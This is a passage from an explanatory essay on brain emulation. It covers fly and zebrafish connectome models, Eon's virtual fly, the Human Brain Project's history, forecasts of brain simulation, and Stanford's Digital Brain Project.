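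But the 50 versions did not all find the same solution, even though they had identical wiring and the same task. In real flies, one kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion. In the model, it preferred upward motion in some versions and downward motion in others, and in the rest it had no preference. The versions with the correct preference did the task slightly better on average, with an error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups. Such small differences would be an unreliable basis for choosing among models. A measurement from a real neuron makes the choice easier, because the versions with the correct T4 response also had the correct responses in two of its input neurons.

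Predicting responses to direction well required both the wiring and training on the task. With the full connectome and random settings, the model predicted responses to light and dark well but responses to direction poorly. Trained versions built only from which cell types connect also did poorly. This approach should be harder to apply to regions whose function is less obvious, since researchers need to know what a circuit does before they can train a model to do the same.

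### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company working towards brain emulation, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and began to eat. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. The company's technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more cautiously describes the fly as an integration of published models.

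| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The wiring map, run with the simple neurons from Shiu's model |
| Vision | Lappalainen's trained model, with little influence on what the fly does |
| Body | A published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Mappings chosen by hand |

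Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a commentary on the work, gives a count of 139,255 neurons for the map. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes information between brain and body. Taste or virtual dust activates sensory neurons, activity spreads through the simulated brain, and the program reads a few of the descending neurons, which normally carry commands to the body. Two types control turning, for example, and another sets forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups.

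Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The brain model could signal a turn, but trained controllers, rather than the wiring, generated the movements of the six legs. In a real fly, much of that work happens in the nerve cord, which Eon did not model. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which describes a map of both brain and cord, shows that motor neurons receive their main influence from sensory cells in the same part of the body, so Eon's model lacks a large part of the fly's movement control.

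The virtual fly has almost no learning or changes of internal state, so it cannot remember where it found food or lose interest in it when full. Eon acknowledged this and wrote that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full behaviour. Nexithon Technologies nevertheless credits the virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure appears to come from Shiu's 164 predictions, which tested the brain model without a body.

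Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues responded with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between them, and got the fly to walk. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model that Eon used, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, by then head of engineering at Eon, partly agreed, telling the magazine that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

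The sphinx is a strong warning that a realistic gait is no evidence of a realistic brain. Other researchers had already used trained controllers to make a simulated fly walk and fly, as *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* describes. The sphinx is a less exact test of Eon's fly, because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it set its own links by hand, which gives them less freedom to compensate for the wrong brain. Reviewers for the journal eLife also pointed out that the worm's circuits produce their own rhythms, which may have helped the sphinx walk, and asked Brunton's team to try a random network in place of the worm's.

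Shiu's shuffling test showed that the feeding response depends on the wiring. Eon needs the same control for its virtual fly, but the company's account includes no results with shuffled connections. The eLife reviewers complained that the original claims came without a paper or code, which makes them hard for others to check.

### Criteria and benchmarks

Whether a model like this counts as an emulation depends on the standard. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a minimal brain emulation must:

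- include approximately all the neurons
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- represent different cell types
- use point neurons or something more detailed
- work at the timescale of spikes.

Shiu's model comes close to a minimal emulation, but it gives every neuron the same electrical properties. It contains about 91 percent of the fly brain's neurons, which meets the full report's 90 percent threshold for a whole brain but not the 95 percent threshold in this shorter version. BAAIWorm has too few neurons to qualify. The requirements don't include learning, so a minimal emulation might never form a memory.

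A model's accuracy needs a separate test, for example whether it can predict neural activity that was not in its training data. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2025, uses a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. The fish responded to nine kinds of visual display, such as moving stripes and flashes of light. Models train on parts of the recording from eight of the displays, then predict the activity that follows in the remaining parts and in the ninth display.

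Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network directly on the video of the brain. It did better than models of individual neurons' activity when both used only a short stretch of past data, and about equally well when they used more. Predictions became less reliable further ahead, and training on two additional fish did not help.

These models can all score well without resembling a brain. The recording has only about one image per second, so it also cannot test spike timing. It is promising mainly because researchers are mapping the same fish's wiring, which will let them check whether a connectome improves the predictions. An earlier study gives some reason to expect it will. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) built a simple model from about 3,000 neurons in one zebrafish's brainstem, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other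 fish.

Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour and responses to stimulation as well as predictions of activity. This seems right, because many models can fit the same recording and a trained controller can easily produce a convincing walk.

### Whether computing power was the obstacle

The worm is the clearest case against blaming hardware. Updating 302 simple neurons every tenth of a millisecond, at 10 operations each, takes about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s. A Cray supercomputer could do that when the connectome came out in 1986. A very detailed model would have been out of reach then, but is easy now. With 10,000 compartments per neuron, the number Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for human neurons, and 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, the worm needs

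302 × 10^4 × 1,200 × 10^3 ≈ 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

That is about a fifteenth of what a $999 graphics card from 2025 can do.

The fly's brain is not much harder to simulate. By the same count, updating the neurons in Shiu's model takes about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of its 50 million synapses received ten spikes per second and each spike took 100 operations, the synapses would add 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The total is about a thousandth of the card's capacity. Nexithon Technologies reports that hobbyists were running the male fly's whole nervous system inside video games within days of the map's release.

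Faster computers have still helped by letting Lappalainen and colleagues train 50 versions of a model instead of one, and by making it practical to trace neurons through millions of images. But in both animals the models fail because measurements are missing, or because modellers have left out processes such as neuropeptide signalling and learning. For example, Shiu and colleagues did not know how often each neuron fires at rest, and more FLOP/s would not have supplied that measurement.

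Hardware becomes a serious constraint for a mouse or human brain, but the measurements also become harder. The largest recordings in mice follow about a million neurons at once, roughly 1 percent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron to remain extremely difficult. They propose studying worms, flies and fish to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. They would then apply those rules to larger brains, though nobody has yet shown that the rules would work there.

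## How forecasts of brain simulation have fared

Kurzweil predicted what other people would build, but Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project modelled neurons in detail, won European funding to carry out his own forecast. His attempt to simulate a human brain by a stated date is the best funded so far.

### Markram's ten years

Markram started Blue Brain in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. By 2009 his team had modelled a column of rat cortex, a narrow cylinder of tissue containing about 10,000 neurons. That July he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years".

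Steven Novella, the neurologist who later commented on Kurzweil's quarrel with Myers, doubted the date in NeuroLogica Blog's *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009). Markram had said that each model neuron needed the processing power of a laptop, so his team ran the column on an IBM Blue Gene computer with 10,000 processors. For the 100 billion neurons Novella assumed in a human brain, that means

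10^11 ÷ 10^4 = 10^7 such computers.

Making a single supercomputer ten million times as powerful would take a little over 23 doublings, or about 35 years at one doubling every 18 months (Novella gave 36). Ten years would bring only a hundredfold improvement, leaving Markram short by a factor of 100,000. The fastest supercomputer did improve at roughly that rate, from 1.1 petaFLOP/s in June 2009 to 149 petaFLOP/s in June 2019.

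Hardware limits alone would have kept Markram from meeting his forecast unless he drastically simplified his simulated neurons. He was unlikely to do that, since four months after the talk he attacked IBM's cat-scale simulation for using neurons without branches.

*The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), published on the tenth anniversary of Markram's forecast, concluded that he "did not succeed." Blue Brain's main published model, from 2015, had about 31,000 neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, but they used the simple kind Markram had dismissed. According to Asimov Press, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real time, and the researchers extrapolated the network's wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains.

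### What the Human Brain Project set out to do

In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project as one of two "flagships", very large research programmes meant to last ten years.

Accounts of the Human Brain Project's aims differ. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) describes its central aim as a computer simulation of the human brain, with tens of trillions of synapses. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* gives 2023 as the target date for this. But Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* says the key aims included, from the start, tools and infrastructure for studying the brain and its diseases.

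Alain Destexhe, a founding member of the Human Brain Project, thinks the public has confused it with Blue Brain. His paper *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (2021) objected to a documentary that presented the Human Brain Project as purely Markram's creation, and argued that the two projects were very different in scope. This is a fair defence of the many participants who never promised a simulated brain, but a weaker defence of the project as a whole, because its leaders gave the simulation such prominence when they presented it.

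The project also received only about half of the roughly €1.19 billion budget given in early reports. According to Scientific American, it received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU.

### The protest and the change of direction

On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project. Within three weeks, more than 700 scientists and students had signed it. The project's leaders had recently decided to cut back its experimental and cognitive neuroscience, which many researchers thought was the part most likely to explain how the brain works.

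*Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) supported the goal of understanding the brain and accepted that it deserved a large public investment, but objected to how the project was spending the money. The signatories blamed the project's narrow focus for dividing the field and driving members away. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reports that they also accused the project's leaders of opaque decision-making.

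Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud centre in Portugal, called the Human Brain Project a narrow information-technology effort without "a realistic plan for understanding brain function", contrary to how its leaders had sold it (Scientific American, *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*). Peter Dayan, who directed computational neuroscience at University College London, told The Guardian that the project's apparent goal of building a larger simulation was "radically premature" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020).

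The project's leaders replied that the letter divided the field, but acknowledged that its signatories had important concerns. In New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, they said their fundamental aim was to serve neuroscience, medicine and computing. The Commission defended the project's right to set its own research agenda but agreed to examine its management, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

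In 2015 a Commission review panel repeated some of the criticisms and called for reform. The project changed its leadership and turned towards building shared tools. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) described the new goal as an information hub that would give neuroscientists data, software and mathematical models.

### What the money bought

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. Its lasting product is EBRAINS, an online research infrastructure that, according to *Human Brain Project Partnering Projects Meeting*, emerged from the project. The European Commission also credits the project with a detailed atlas of the human brain. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports 3,137 publications, including 2,252 journal articles, from more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries.

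Defenders of the Human Brain Project rate these results highly. The foreword to *Human Brain Project - 10 Years Assessment* claims a "paradigm shift in brain research". *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a 2024 paper whose lead author, Katrin Amunts, was the project's scientific director, lists findings on learning, vision, sleep, consciousness and navigation. It also describes the project's 2013 goal as a deeper understanding of the brain, leaving out the simulation that had made the project famous.

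As the project closed, Yves Frégnac, one of its early critics, compared it in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) to a ship that has to stay on course once launched because so much money depends on it. He suggested that leaders of large projects often leave criticism unanswered as a way of managing the work, and asked what they could have done instead to produce better science.

Both sides have a reasonable argument because they are judging different things. The project produced much useful research and infrastructure, but its publication counts don't show that it came close to its original target. Its failure also doesn't prove that a better-managed project would have succeeded. The project largely gave up the target after two years, and even the full €1.19 billion would have covered only a fraction of Wellcome's 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain.

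### The complexity brake

Eight years before Markram's deadline, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the reasoning behind Kurzweil's dates. Kurzweil expected brain scanning and modelling to improve exponentially, and often compared them to genome sequencing. He pointed out that halfway through the fifteen-year Human Genome Project, researchers had sequenced only about 1 percent of the genome. Critics thought the project was failing, but 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent, and the project finished on time.

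Allen and Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that research on complicated systems does not progress this way. They used the term "complexity brake" for the way scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system more closely. They also argued that conceptual breakthroughs arrive unpredictably, and that new ideas sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

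They also argued that a better map would not be enough, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let a programmer simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlighted this comparison, and forty years of work on the worm *C. elegans* has largely supported their argument.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine and again in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*. He called Allen's objections "scientist's pessimism", according to Big Think. He argued that scientists working on the next generation of a technology are so absorbed in its difficulties that they cannot imagine the tenth generation. He also repeated his argument that the genome is too small to contain a separate design for every circuit in the brain.

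The book gave him a more specific answer to the complexity brake. He told O'Keefe that the whole cortex "runs the same algorithm", using a module of about 100 neurons repeated some 300 million times. In his account, each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy. If he is right, neuroscientists have one small circuit to explain, and each new region should be easier to study than the last. But 300 million modules of 100 neurons make 30 billion neurons, almost twice as many as the cortex contains. More importantly, nobody has shown that one algorithm explains what all the cortical regions do.

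Evidence since 2011 has supported each side on a different point. Allen and Greaves were right that more data can reveal more complexity. Randi's experiments on worms, for example, found signals that the wiring map does not show. But complexity does not hinder every simulation equally, since Shiu's very simple model predicted much of a fly's feeding response.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three routes to human-level software that Allen considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that developers could not write such software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They were wrong, and this mistake matters more to Kurzweil's wider forecast, because developers have since built highly capable language models without that understanding. The complexity brake remains a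 serious objection to forecasts about brains, but it no longer looks like a general obstacle to powerful AI.

### Whether brain research is like genome sequencing

The genome project had a fixed target, about three billion letters in a definite order, so researchers could measure progress as a percentage and extrapolate it. A connectome is a similar target, because researchers can count the neurons they have traced and check the connections for errors. But an explanation of how the brain works has no agreed length, so nobody can say what percentage of it neuroscientists have.

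The analogy also works against Kurzweil because reading the genome did not quickly lead to understanding it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes the journalist Nicholas Wade's judgement, ten years after the first draft, that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in looking for the roots of common disease. That judgement is now dated, since doctors use genome data to diagnose rare diseases and choose cancer drugs, but these benefits came much more slowly than the sequencing.

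Growth in some measures of brain research can be compared with growth in sequencing and computing. The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, reports in *how far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) that scientists can record about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago. The other doubling times in the table are calculated from records and prices over the periods shown.

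| Measure | Change | Time to double (or halve, for costs) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001–2022 | About $95 million to $500 | 1.2 years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2011–2026 | 209-fold rise | 1.9 years |
| Neurons recorded at once, past 25 years | About 100-fold rise | 3.8 years |
| Neurons in the largest complete connectome, 1986–2026 | 302 to 166,700 | 4.4 years |
| Cost per mapped neuron, 1986–2026 | About $16,500 to $100 | 5.4 years |

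All three brain measures have improved enormously, but much more slowly than sequencing or computing. The number of neurons recorded at once rose 100-fold in 25 years. If it had doubled every year, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2005 for the resolution of brain scanners, it would have risen about 33-million-fold. The volume of raw data may have come closer to his rate, since images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex now contain about 10^15 voxels, though most of those voxels provide little information about how the tissue computes.

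The trends in the table are too irregular to predict when all 86 billion neurons in a human brain could be recorded or mapped. At the average rates, recording them all, up from a million today, would take about 60 years, and mapping them would take more than 80. But almost 40 years passed between the maps of the worm's 302 neurons and the fly larva's 3,000, and then the largest map grew to 140,000 neurons within about a year. The next such jump could come sooner than the averages suggest or take another 40 years.

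Nobody has a comparable series for how well models reproduce brains. Repeated scores on a fixed test could provide one. ZAPBench, the benchmark for predicting a zebrafish's neural activity, is a step towards that, but it dates only from 2025 and is too recent to show a trend.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now working on emulation expect to emulate the brains of small animals first. Zanichelli and colleagues think emulating brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible this decade. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, where their co-author Anton Arkhipov is an investigator, reported an estimate of three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish, which means 2029 to 2034.

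This forecast has better support than Markram's had. The fly's wiring is already mapped, the zebrafish's is nearly mapped, and an ordinary graphics card can run simple models of either brain. The main remaining work is to measure how the cells behave and how their connections change.

How soon the forecast comes true also depends on the definition of an emulation. The minimal standard in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* does not require the model to learn, and Shiu's fly model already comes close to meeting it. Maximilian Schons, who led the report, argues in his Asimov Press essay that a viable emulation must include changes in the wiring caused by activity, along with some non-neuronal cells and systems such as hormones. No existing model of any animal has all of these. Someone could therefore announce a fly emulation in 2030 that meets the first standard but falls well short of the second.

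Schons expects success with a human brain "likely in the next few decades". He writes that he found the idea absurd in 2023, when he read Wellcome's estimates for the mouse. He changed his mind after a year of research, mainly because he now thinks new methods could make a mouse map affordable. But he says that success requires further breakthroughs and an enormous investment, and that only a few hundred researchers work on the problem.

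Cheaper mapping is a good reason to expect a mouse connectome sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect a working human emulation, because the worm C. elegans has had a connectome since 1986 and still has no complete emulation. A forecast for the "next few decades" is also too vague to test before the middle of the century.

Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues put more weight on measurement in their review of the prospects for digital twins, models that represent a particular living person and change as the person does. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they argue that a twin can be only as accurate as the measurements behind it. No microscope can map every synapse in a living brain, so they expect human twins to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about cell types and connections,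 and scans of the whole brain.

That goal is much less ambitious than copying every synapse. It doesn't conflict with Schons's forecast, which is about an emulation built from a preserved brain, but it rules out using the same method to follow someone throughout their life.

### Could AI shorten the work?

Most of these forecasts assume that people will do the research at roughly the present pace, but advanced AI could change that. AI that corrected its own mistakes when tracing neurons would remove the need for proofreading, the largest expense in mapping a mammal's brain. AI could also write simulation code, search for models that fit the recordings and choose the most informative experiments.

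Even if proofreading cost nothing, imaging a human brain at the price per cubic millimetre in Wellcome's mouse brain estimate would cost roughly $500 billion to $700 billion. AI might help engineers design far cheaper microscopes, but people would still have to build them, prepare the tissue and test the results.

Research on learning is harder to speed up. To discover how synapses change over days, researchers have to watch living tissue for days, and the microscopes that show synapses in the most detail destroy the tissue they examine. Memory also depends on sleep, stress and hormones, and a model fitted to short laboratory experiments could easily get their effects wrong. Very capable AI might find clues in existing data that people have missed, but without new measurements it could not tell which of several models that fit the same data is correct.

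The order of the experiments also sets a minimum time. Scanning a human brain destroys it, so a team that later discovered it had missed an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. The team would be sensible to test the whole procedure on mice first, perhaps several times. AI could shorten each round of tests, and more machines could run in parallel, but the team would still have to finish the mouse tests before it could rely on the method in a person.

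AI therefore seems likely to shorten the decades-long wait that Schons forecasts, possibly by a lot, but emulation would still require more than software. AI may also change why people want emulations. Schons first became interested in them because he hoped that models based on human brains would make advanced AI safer. He is now less certain about that, given how fast AI is developing.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

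The newest large project aims instead to train an AI model on recordings of brain activity. Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the project on 2 November 2026 and plans to record about 14,000 hours of activity from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford would not disclose the amount, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026).

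The researchers will record brain activity with a powerful MRI machine and a helmet of magnetic sensors. The MRI machine tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show where the brain is active to within about a millimetre but lag behind the activity. The helmet tracks activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned studies, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The team will train the model to predict the recordings, then test it on conditions and datasets not used in training.

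In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this would be a simulation and not an emulation, because the model only has to match the brain's measured outputs. Meta's TRIBE v2, for example, predicts brain scans without modeling the brain's neurons or their wiring. It passes text, sound and video through three existing AI models and translates the results into a predicted scan. Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of MRI recordings from 720 people. On one high-quality dataset, its predictions correlated with the group's average response about twice as well as a typical participant's own scan did, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*.

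Brain scans also contain too little detail to determine the wiring. An MRI scan reduces a cubic millimetre of cortex, with its 150 million or so synapses, to one number at a time. The Stanford plan allows about 140 hours per person, or 500,000 seconds. If the scanner spent all that time recording 1.2 million cubic millimetres of brain once a second, it would produce

(1.2 × 10^6) × (5 × 10^5) = 6 × 10^11 numbers.

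A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, more than 150 times the number of measurements. The real shortage would be worse, because neighbouring measurements are so similar that many add little information.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model could nevertheless recover finer detail than either scanner records. It argues that few models would match the spatial pattern, the timing and the person's behaviour at once, so one that did might also predict what electrodes inside the brain would measure.

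Some evidence from mice is encouraging. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes a model of the visual cortex trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching action films. The model predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos, and inferred some of the neurons' anatomical features from their activity alone. But it was trained on recordings of individual neurons, which human scanners cannot make.

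Lappalainen's fly models give a reason for doubt, because their internal solutions differed even with identical wiring, and the Stanford model will have no wiring map. *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, in The Brighter Side of News, makes the same point about models that each have only 90 brain regions and were fitted to the scans of nearly 7,000 people. Such a model can reproduce a person's scan without identifying the biological processes that produced it.

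A good predictive model could still be very useful. Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, wants to know where doctors should intervene to make a diseased brain healthy. This requires a model that can predict the effects of interventions, which is harder than predicting scans of an undisturbed brain. Researchers could test the model by stimulating patients' brains and comparing the results with its predictions. A model could pass that test without containing anyone's memories.
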